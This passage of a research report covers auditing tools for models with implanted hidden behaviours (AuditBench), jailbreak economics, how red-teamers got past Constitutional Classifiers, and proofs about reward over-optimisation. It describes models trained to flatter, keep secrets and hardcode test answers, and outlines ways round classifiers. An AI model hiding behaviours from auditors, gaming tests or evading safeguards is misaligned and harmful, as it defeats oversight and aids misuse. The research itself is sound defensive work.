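One of these six models is sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific legislation. The investigator identified this in one of 16 audits with plain chat, eight with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with each of two scaffolded tools. The sparse autoencoders helped by showing features related to AI governance. None of the white-box tools helped with the models that flatter Anthropic's researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, the investigator found the flattery in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained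 model with the milder secrecy training and in 14 of 16 audits of its demonstration-trained counterpart. When the models had to write a user's message, they invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then checked how the models treated such users.

### Why good evidence may not help the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. They ran each one on a fixed set of prompts and asked an AI model that knew the hidden behaviour whether the output contained strong evidence of it. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the investigator's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three causes.

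Investigators use good tools too little. In two thirds of the audits that offered unscaffolded text completion, the investigator never tried it. On the document-trained behaviours that scaffolded text completion reliably brings out, the investigator succeeded only about 15% of the time with the unscaffolded version. When the investigator could write the start of a model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway. Scaffolding makes these choices for the investigator, which probably explains much of its advantage.

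Noisy tools can also distract an investigator from questions that would have worked. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they did not have, which the investigator then wasted effort on. Petri also distracted the investigator. The researchers had run it on every target beforehand and gave the investigator summaries of the 50 most worrying or bizarre conversations. After reading them, the investigator questioned the target only about a third as often as it did with plain chat. In half of these audits, it tested ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. On document-trained models with the milder secrecy training, Petri lowered the success rate by 5 points, and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

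Sometimes the investigator sees the right evidence but draws the wrong conclusion, because thinking of the right hypothesis is harder than checking it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. Sparse autoencoders picked out features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grows steadily more excited as a conversation continues. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

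AuditBench ranks combinations of a tool and an investigator, so a better investigator might change the order. A human expert might get more from sparse autoencoders than Haiku 4.5 did. Sheshadri and colleagues think scaffolding may matter less as agents become more capable.

### Which tools can be ranked without weights

One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A person who accepts the criteria can then prefer it without deciding how much each criterion matters. If each method is better than the other on at least one criterion, neither dominates. A ranking that leaves such pairs unordered is called a partial order.

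A developer can treat the four groups of models as four criteria. Plain chat then dominates honesty steering, which Sheshadri and colleagues found harmful on all four, so the developer can reject that version of steering without weighting the criteria. Scaffolded text completion comes close to dominating plain chat. It is far ahead on document-trained models, but the two are too close to separate on the hardest group.

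Neither the white-box tools as a class nor plain chat ranks above the other overall. If all four groups matter equally, the gains and losses in the table nearly cancel out. If the developer cares only about the first and last groups, the white-box tools come out ahead when the first gets more than about 36% of the weight, because their 6.7-point gain there then outweighs their 3.8-point loss in the last. The developer therefore has to judge which of the two groups better resembles the model that needs auditing, because AuditBench can't show this.

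Petri and plain chat are unordered for a different reason. Petri's average is lower, but it finds some behaviours that plain chat usually misses. When the implanted behaviour was deferring to users who are wrong, the investigator identified it in 41 of 64 audits with Petri's conversations and in only 17 with plain chat. When it was withholding information if users might harm animals, the figures were 37 with Petri and 60 with plain chat. Averaged over these two behaviours, the tools look interchangeable, at 78 and 77 of 128 audits. The average doesn't show how much a tool adds to the others (its marginal value). Someone worried about deference should choose Petri, and someone with time for two audits might well want both.

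One tool is less likely to dominate another as the number of criteria grows. If a developer treated each of the 56 models as a separate criterion, even a much better tool would probably lose on at least one by chance, since each tool gets only 16 attempts per model. Researchers therefore have to group the models or ignore small differences.

### Later tools and a corrected benchmark

Sheshadri and colleagues found that in about a fifth of the investigator's transcripts, the target had gone on to invent a reply from the user. They traced this to the data for the stronger secrecy training, where an average of 11% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. The March 2026 account had put plain chat at about 37% and listed scaffolded user sampling first among the best tools, but scaffolded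 text completion leads in the corrected results.

The correction complicates comparisons with newer tools. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. The investigator succeeded in 59% of audits with this tool, against 53% with the next-best tool. The best tool in the corrected results scores 58.0%, so the 53% probably comes from the uncorrected models. The 59% therefore doesn't show that the add-on beats scaffolded text completion. *LoRAcles* also claims the best result on AuditBench, using a language model that reads the changes training made to another model's weights.

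The poor performance of white-box tools surprised some researchers. The models had been trained to keep secrets when questioned, but not to hide them from tools that read activations, so white-box tools seemed to have an advantage. In the LessWrong discussion of *AuditBench*, one commenter took the result as meaningful evidence against using this kind of interpretability for audits. Another replied that it was mainly evidence against the current tools, because researchers had explored only a small part of the possible white-box methods.

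Later work on honesty steering, the worst tool in the ranking, gives some support to the second view. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) rebuilt the tool with new example data and a different way of applying the steering. On document-trained models, the rebuilt tool found the hidden behaviour in about 83% to 91% of audits, compared with 35% to 39% for the original and 42% to 44% without steering. A dominated tool may therefore be a poor implementation of a good idea.

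The result covers only document-trained models, on which several other tools also do well. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that a method that isolates the strongest component of the changes to a model's weights also brought large gains on document-trained models but almost none on demonstration-trained ones.

### Whether implanted faults resemble real ones

AuditBench uses implanted behaviours because scoring an investigator's guesses requires knowing the right answer. But developers mainly want to find unintended faults, which may be harder to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the narrow training used to implant a behaviour changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model, whereas a fault that emerges over the whole of training may be more diffuse.

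These tests also require models that actually show their hidden behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which use Qwen3-14B instead of Llama. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Only seven passed, so an investigator who finds nothing in one of the other six has not necessarily made a mistake. This doesn't directly undermine the main ranking, because that ranking comes from the Llama models, all of which showed their behaviours more strongly than untrained Llama did.

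In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the tools' results depend on the way a behaviour is implanted. They used seven training methods to give each of 61 small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Within each set of models, they adjusted the training so that the quirk appeared about equally often. AuditBench does not control for this, so some of the differences between its groups of models may come from how strongly the models show their behaviours.

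Even with this control, the success of four white-box techniques varied widely with the training method. A training method that made the quirk easy to find for one behaviour or base model often didn't do so for another. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers mixed it into part of a model's original training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. It was harder still to find when they trained a new model on the outputs of one that already had it. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16% of the time in these new models, compared with 41% in models trained directly.

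The models had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were benign, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models with dangerous faults. The results still suggest that conventional model organisms make white-box tools look better than they would in a real audit. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models built in many different ways, and *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking whether a model's activations and written reasoning look natural before using the model as a test.

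## Attackers who search for the remaining gaps

Testers measure a method's failure rate on cases they choose, but attackers look for cases in which the method fails. A filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests will almost certainly stop someone who makes one on impulse, but it gives much less protection against someone who keeps trying until a request gets through.

### Repeated attempts

If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

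1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Cutting the chance per attempt to 0.1% lowers that to about 10%, but an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts still has about a 63% chance. Software can send thousands of requests cheaply, so a developer can't assume that attackers will give up early.

The formula also assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. If the developer notices each failed attempt with probability *d* and then bans the attacker, every attempt has three possible outcomes. It succeeds with probability *p*, leads to a ban with probability (1 − *p*)*d*, or changes nothing, in which case the attacker tries again. Someone who continues until one of the first two happens will succeed with probability

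*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

| Chance that the developer detects a failed attempt | Attacker's chance of success if *p* is 1% | Attacker's chance of success if *p* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, with a limit of 100 attempts | 63% | 10% |
| 1%, no limit | 50% | 9% |
| 10%, no limit | 9% | 1% |
| 50%, no limit | 2% | 0.2% |

Even a detector that misses 90% of failed attempts reduces the attacker's chance of success from 63% to 9%. But this only works if a banned attacker can't easily come back. At that detection rate, an account lasts about nine attempts on average, so an attacker with ten accounts gets about 92 attempts and a 62% chance of success.

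AI companies monitor use and ban accounts. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic discovered through monitoring that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. The newspaper also reports that experts consider this approach flawed because companies have to track a huge volume of activity and are wary of banning legitimate users. A banned attacker can also download an open model and try to remove its safeguards.

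Independence is a strong assumption, and it can make the formula overestimate or underestimate how often attackers succeed. If one attacker in 100 knows a method that always works and the other 99 never succeed, the average success rate is 1%, but a randomly chosen attacker still has only a 1% chance of succeeding after 100 attempts. The formula can also underestimate success because attackers learn from refusals, so their fiftieth attempt may be much better than their first. Once they find a gap, they can reuse it and tell others. The formula gives good reason not to trust a single-attempt failure rate, but it is a poor way to predict how often real attackers will succeed.

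### A proof that some gap always remains

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argues that developers cannot close every gap. His proof adapts the incompleteness theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth.

Vassilev treats a system's guardrails as a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the program can verify. The argument then has four steps:

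1. There are infinitely many prohibited prompts, because anyone can make a prohibited prompt longer without making it acceptable.
2. For any number *n*, only finitely many computer programs have a length of *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. Infinitely many prohibited prompts are therefore too complex for any program that short to output.
3. If the checker could verify this fact about even one prompt, someone could write a program that goes through all prohibited prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt whose proof the checker accepts.
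4. That program would be short. Apart from a fixed part, it only has to store the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. If *n* is large enough, the program is shorter than *n* but outputs a prompt that no program so short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the fact.

Every checker therefore misses some truth about prohibited prompts, and Vassilev concludes that some prompts will get past any policy. He gives a second version of the theorem for real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, but far too large to test them all.

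It is questionable whether a checker that misses some truths must also miss some attacks. The missed truth is about the length of computer programs, and a guardrail doesn't need to know it to recognise a dangerous prompt. The theorem would apply even to a useless filter that blocked every prompt, and no attack would get past that filter. The conclusion therefore needs a further assumption, such as that the system must accept a wide range of ordinary language. Vassilev argues separately that human language is so ambiguous that people can disguise a harmful request in effectively limitless ways. This practical argument is probably more persuasive than the formal one. It also fits developers' experience. Anthropic suspects, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that no developer can currently build a model that resists every attack.

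Even if the proof is correct, it shows only that a successful prompt exists, not how rare such prompts are, how much effort it takes to find one, or whether the model's answer would help the attacker. A safeguard that fails on one prompt in ten and a safeguard that fails on one in a trillion are equally imperfect by this standard, so the proof doesn't help choose between them. It also doesn't show that guardrails are hopeless. Vassilev points out that the proof gives attackers no method for finding such prompts, and that a prompt that worked against an old set of rules may fail against an updated one.

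According to a June 2026 NIST announcement, Vassilev instead recommends that developers keep employing red teams (people who attack a system to find its faults), update their guardrails against whatever the red teams discover, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new weakness take more resources than attackers have.

### The cost of finding a successful attack

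If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds independently with probability *p*, an attacker spends *c*/*p* on average to succeed once. At $2 per attempt and a success rate of one in 1,000, that is $2,000. Unlike a failure rate, this figure can be compared directly with an attacker's budget. It might deter someone who is merely curious, but not a criminal group.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, show how a developer could use an estimate of the effort it takes to evade its safeguards. Their hypothetical developer makes this estimate by having a red team attack the safeguards, then enters it into a mathematical model of how much the AI system would help people do harm. The aim is a complete argument that the remaining risk is low, which a failure rate alone can't provide.

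*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimated the cost of attacking four leading models in July 2026. The researchers combined known jailbreak techniques (ways of getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse), most of them from public sources, into 1,000 random attacks and another 500 guided by experts. The requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The researchers called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one area.

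| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

For the last two models, Timm and colleagues could estimate only a minimum cost, because a test without successes gives only an upper bound on the success rate. The estimates for the four models, including these minimums, differ by more than a factor of a hundred. Other ways of estimating the cost changed the amounts but not how the models ranked.

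Success rates also depended heavily on the attacker. Only 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%. The experts mostly did better at the same weak points instead of finding new ones. When Timm and colleagues ranked the ten combinations of these two models with the five areas by average success rate, random and expert-guided attacks gave nearly the same order. Random search may therefore be good at showing where a model is weak, but it badly understates the size of the weakness.

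An estimate of what it costs to find a jailbreak may not apply to later attackers, who may pay almost nothing once the first attacker publishes the method. If a jailbreak costs $100,000 to find and 1,000 people use it, the cost averages $100 per use. It therefore matters how soon the developer discovers the jailbreak and blocks it. According to The Indian Express, some attackers keep their methods private so that companies won't close the gap before they can use it.

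The cost of attacking one model may also matter little if attackers can use another. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists blocked by one model's safeguards could look for a model that will help them. If two models are equally capable and one costs $58 to break, making the other more secure does little to stop someone who can use either.

### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, while in an adaptive test the attacker knows the method and adjusts to it. Static tests are inexpensive, easy to repeat, and fair in that every method faces the same attacks. But developers often build their defences with those attacks in mind, so a good score may only mean that the defences handle attacks that were already known.

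In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks and defeated most of them.

The FAR.AI leaderboard is a static test, even where experts chose the combinations. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out methods that repeatedly query a model and adjust to its answers, though they plan to include these in later editions. They therefore treat their standard as a minimum. Simple, widely available methods are enough to attack a model that fails, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

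The results of an adaptive test depend on who the attackers are and what resources they have. Ten skilled people with a month and a large reward will find weaknesses that two volunteers would miss in an afternoon. "No jailbreak found" therefore means little unless the report also states how many hours and queries the attackers used, what reward they were offered and what they knew about the system. Adaptive tests are also harder to compare, because two defences rarely face the same people with the same incentives.

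### Constitutional Classifiers from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for one defence and its successors, so readers can follow how attackers and developers responded to each other. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. A language model without safety training used the list to write examples of both kinds, and the researchers trained two classifiers on them. One checks requests, and the other checks answers as the protected model writes them and can stop them partway through.

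The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that obtained answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They described the system to participants and told them which of their submitted answers had passed, so the test was adaptive. They estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the test (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

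None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine did so for more than six questions. When the researchers required the same detail as an unprotected model, no report succeeded on more than five. In the best reports, the participants had mostly exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading, not in the classifiers. A programming error made one report seem to contain a universal jailbreak, because it let through a little more text after the classifier had ordered the answer to stop.

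Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random sample of the participants' prompts against different versions of the system. The attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training, 2% with the request classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The 14% rate was low because many participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards.

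The prototype was unusable because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. It refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of a collection of unfamiliar attacks from 86% to less than 5%, but this was a static test, and nobody had spent thousands of hours attacking this version. The record against human attackers and the low refusal rate therefore come from two different systems.

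*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reported further attacks on its own version of the practical 2025 design, which used separate classifiers for requests and answers. Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that obtained answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Four of these worked on all eight questions, and the participants who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. A common weakness of the design was that the answer classifier judged an answer without seeing the request.

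Exploiting this made the model's answers less accurate. When the researchers applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may therefore receive bad advice. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the large difference between the two attacks suggests that others could reduce accuracy less.

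They made three successive changes. First, they used an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the request. Next, they split the check into two stages, so that a classifier needing less compute screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones, about a tenth, to a more accurate classifier. Finally, they made the first stage a "probe", a very simple classifier that needs almost no extra compute because it reads activations the model has already computed.

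| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost of the safeguard (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two-stage with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

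The final version's clearest improvement is that it uses about a 29th as much computation as the 2025 design. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold saving because they compare it with the exchange classifier, which uses more computation than the 2025 design. The final version also refuses slightly less real traffic than the 2025 design, though slightly more than the two versions in between. The refusal rate fell from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%, but the change in design can't explain all of that fall, since the researchers' own version of the old design refused only 0.073%.

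The gain in security is less certain. At the old design's rate, participants would have found between three and four vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. Even if the new version were no better, they would find one or none by chance more than 10% of the time. The test conditions also changed. The researchers replaced half of the questions, raised the maximum reward from $25,000 to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with marking schemes, and the versions protected different Claude models. There is stronger evidence that the newer designs as a group are more secure, because participants found only eight vulnerabilities in them in almost a million queries.

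The final version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak. The participant who found its one high-risk vulnerability needed 30 hours, but that understates the expected effort of an attack because it leaves out the time of everyone who searched and failed. If an hour of skilled work costs $100, the successful search cost $3,000 and all the searching together cost about $174,000. Someone planning an attack can't know in advance who will succeed, so they should expect a cost closer to the second figure. A single discovery is too little data to estimate that cost with any precision.

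Even a careful adaptive test can miss attacks that people outside it find. No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools, as Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote. They recommend regular testing by human attackers because developers who rely only on artificial test sets may tune their defences to a limited number of cases.

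### Developers' safeguards in 2026

Classifiers are only part of what developers now use against serious misuse. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, which the AI governance research organisation published in August 2026, describes five practices. Each affects a different part of an attacker's search:

- **Filtering training data:** developers remove dangerous material before training, so that a successful attacker gets less from the model.
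- **Post-training:** developers teach the finished model to refuse dangerous requests, which lowers the chance that any one attempt succeeds.
- **Monitoring:** developers watch how people use the model, which raises the chance of detection.
- **Access control:** developers restrict who can use the model, which reduces the number of people who can try and makes it harder to return after a ban.
- **Evaluation before release:** tests do not stop an attacker directly, but developers use the results to set the conditions of release and improve the other safeguards.

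Developers can strictly limit who uses a model. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic released Claude Mythos to only a small number of organisations because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software. OpenAI later took a similar approach with its own technology. Limiting access this way avoids millions of anonymous attackers, but it also excludes nearly everyone who would use the model well.

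Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 more widely and relied on several safeguards together, an approach it explained in a statement that IT-Online reprinted in *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026). The company did not expect to prevent every jailbreak. It aimed to make any jailbreak either narrow, so that it unlocked little, or very expensive to find, and to detect and stop successful attacks quickly. To help with this, it made 30-day retention of customer data mandatory, which it admits harms its relations with customers. Many users had also complained that the safeguards blocked too much.

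On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for all customers. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak. The company replied that the jailbreak was narrow, that other public models could find the same software faults without one, and that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak. The order gave no details of the government's concern, so it is hard to judge who was right. The two sides may have been applying different standards, since a defence that stops all but narrow jailbreaks can count as a success unless the standard is that none should work.

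The models were available again by 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) states that a new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This static result for one known attack doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one. Even with the known attack, a persistent attacker could still get through by retrying, since the classifier missed under 1% of cases rather than none.

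## When small errors in a goal stay small and when they grow

Training can find gaps in a safety method, just as attackers can. When developers train a model to score highly on some measure, they strengthen any behaviour that raises the score, even if it doesn't give people what they wanted. RLHF and several other methods give an AI system a goal that is only approximately right, so their value depends on whether a nearly right goal leads to nearly good results.

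The reward score in RLHF is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Optimising a proxy means looking for behaviour that scores higher on it, and a system optimises harder when it searches longer or among more options. Some proxies remain good measures under hard optimisation, so Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is too pessimistic as a universal rule. Researchers have proved several results about which proxies remain good.

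### A goal that leaves something out

Suppose an AI system divides 100 units of water between a town's farms and its taps. The town values each use by the base-10 logarithm of the water it gets, so the first few units matter far more than the last few. The AI's goal includes only the farms.

| Water for farms | Water for taps | Proxy (farms only) | True value (farms and taps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 1.00 | 2.95 |
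| 50 | 50 | 1.70 | 3.40 |
| 90 | 10 | 1.95 | 2.95 |
| 99 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 99.999 | 0.001 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

At first the AI helps, because the farms had too little water. Then the losses at the taps outweigh the gains on the farms. Between the last two rows, the farms get only 1% more water, while the true value falls by three points.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, a person values several features of the world and always prefers more of each, but the features compete for limited resources. The person gives an AI a fixed proxy that counts only some of the features, and the AI eventually pushes that proxy as high as it can go. The theorem needs two conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of value *u*, the set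 of possible states worth at least *u* must be compact, which means closed and bounded.) And at least one omitted feature must be able to fall very low. The true value then eventually drops below any level one cares to name. The proof has four steps:

1. Choose any level of true value *u*. Among the possible states worth at least *u*, find the one with the highest proxy score. The first condition guarantees that there is one.
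2. Starting from that state, reduce an omitted feature slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy counts. The proxy score rises.
3. Every state with this higher proxy score must be worth less than *u*, because step 1 picked the highest proxy score among all the states worth *u* or more.
4. An AI that keeps optimising will eventually pass the score from step 1, and from then on the true value is below *u*.

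The condition about low values matters in practice because a guaranteed minimum limits the damage. If the town guaranteed its taps 10 units of water, the AI could never push the true value below 2.95, even though its goal would be just as incomplete.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only two of these in the proxy. Whichever two they choose, the true value eventually falls below where it started.

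The theorem covers only one kind of error, a goal that omits something. Suppose the AI's goal counted both uses of water but gave the farms 10% too much weight. The AI would send 52.4 units to the farms and 47.6 to the taps, and the town would lose about 0.001 points. Even if the goal gave the farms ten times too much weight, the true value would be 2.92. In this example, a badly wrong weight does far less damage than a missing feature.

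Some errors in a goal look small but are disastrous. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine Alice choosing vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy them, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An AI that learns her goals from her choices can easily mistake vegetables, a means to health, for something she wants for its own sake.

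An example with three states shows how badly a small error in a learned reward can turn out. Suppose an AI earns 100 points for reaching a goal, but must first spend one step in a preparatory state, where it loses a point. After reaching the goal, it must wait about 100 steps before starting again. Repeating this cycle earns about 0.97 points per step. But if the learned reward mistakenly gives the preparatory state 5 points, staying there appears to earn 5 points per step, while completing the cycle appears to earn only about 1.03. The AI therefore never leaves the preparatory state, and its true score is −1 per step, the worst possible.

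Marklund and colleagues proved their theorem only for this kind of example. They expect the same problem wherever an AI can rarely revisit the states people value most but can easily stay in states that are useful only as preparation. They also show that a standard way of learning rewards from people's choices can produce this error, because people choose partly based on what they expect to happen later.

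### Limiting impact and updating the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies for an incomplete goal. One is to make the AI leave all the omitted features as they are, so that any gain on the proxy is also a real gain. If the farms have 10 units of water, the taps have 60 and 30 are unused, the AI can raise the farms' share to 40 without harming anyone. If all the water is already in use, it can't give the farms any more. The main difficulty is that developers would have to stop the AI from affecting features that nobody has listed.

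The other remedy is to let a person change the goal or switch the AI off at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, this guarantees nothing useful. Before the person can react, the AI might destroy a huge amount of a feature that the proxy omits for a tiny gain on the proxy, so the safest choice is to switch it off immediately.

The result improves if the AI wastes nothing and reduces an omitted feature only as far as doing so raises the proxy. The person can then tell the AI to work on whatever currently gives the most value per unit of resources. If the farms have 10 units of water and the taps have 90, the person tells the AI to increase the farms' supply and halts it when the shares are close to equal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the true value rises at every stage, provided the AI changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates.

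The two remedies guarantee the best possible outcome only when combined. At each update, the proxy includes only the features that are most and least valuable at the margin, and the AI holds all others constant. This guarantee rests on the demanding assumptions that the person can see what is happening, knows which features matter most at that moment, and can still change the goal, and that any damage is reversible. Still, the same incomplete goal can be ruinous if it stays fixed and useful if people revise it in time, so it is a mistake to rank ways of specifying goals without considering how people will correct those goals.

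### Early measurements of reward over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model optimises a learned reward too hard in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they replaced human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the large model would score higher. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and used the large model's score as the true score.

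They optimised using either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 6 when *n* is 1,000.

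If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score closely followed these formulas:

best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

In both formulas, α reflects how fast the true score improves at first, and β reflects how strongly over-optimisation later lowers it. The best-of-*n* score peaks when *d* is α/(2β). It returns to its starting level when *d* is twice that, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-*n* formula to data with *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the scores for *n* up to 60,000.

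The formula implies that the better of two reward models can depend on how hard developers optimise against them. Suppose one has α = 1 and β = 0.25, and the other has α = 0.8 and β = 0.15.

| Amount of optimisation | KL divergence | True score with the first reward model | True score with the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of about 6 answers | 1 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Best of about 150 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
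| Best of about 22,000 | 9 | 0.75 | 1.05 |

A developer who tested only with light optimisation would choose the first model, which is the worse choice for heavy optimisation.

In the experiments, larger reward models and more data both improved true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, but the researchers tried only two sizes.

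Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward, so that the model loses points for moving away from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited the damage but gave no better true score at a given distance from the original model. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, with GPT-4's judgements used as the true score.

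Gao and colleagues' experiments probably leave out some of the worst errors. The experiments treated the large reward model's scores as correct by definition, so they could not capture mistakes in human ratings. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately, and the researchers advise caution in extrapolating the results to systems that can.

### Light and heavy tails

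Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked when a KL penalty can protect against errors in the reward. They write

proxy reward = true value + error

Whether small errors in a goal stay small depends largely on how common very large errors are. An error has a light tail if the chance that it exceeds *t* eventually shrinks at least as fast as an exponential such as e^(−*t*) as *t* grows. The normal distribution has light tails. With a heavy tail, the chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as 1/*t*³ does. Financial returns have heavy tails, so one extreme day can outweigh years of ordinary ones.

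Suppose a model behaves almost exactly as it did before training, but with probability 10/*t* it gives an answer whose error exceeds *t*. However large *t* is, this adds at least 10 points to the average reward. The table shows the resulting KL divergence.

| Chance that the original model's error exceeds *t* | KL divergence if *t* is 1,000 | KL divergence if *t* is 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/*t*³ (heavy tail) | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
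| e^(−*t*) (light tail) | 9.9 | 10.0 |

When the error has a heavy tail, the penalty for gaining 10 points, or any other number, approaches zero as the errors become rarer and more extreme. The resulting model hardly differs from the original, so it is hardly more useful, as long as the true value has a light tail. When the error has a light tail, the penalty for gaining 10 points stays near 10.

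Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed outcome catastrophic Goodhart. In this outcome, the model earns an enormous reward but is on average no better than before training, so the safety method has achieved nothing. The name is a little misleading, because the theorem doesn't predict a disaster.

If the error instead has a light tail and is independent of the true value, the true value of the best policy rises without limit as developers relax the KL penalty (assuming that true value has no upper limit). For example, if the true value and the error are both normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any increase in the proxy is an increase in true value and the other half is error.

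The heavy-tailed theorem shows that useless high-reward policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence, and that this may still produce real improvement. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence fixed, because a model can then raise its reward by making its rare errors more extreme.

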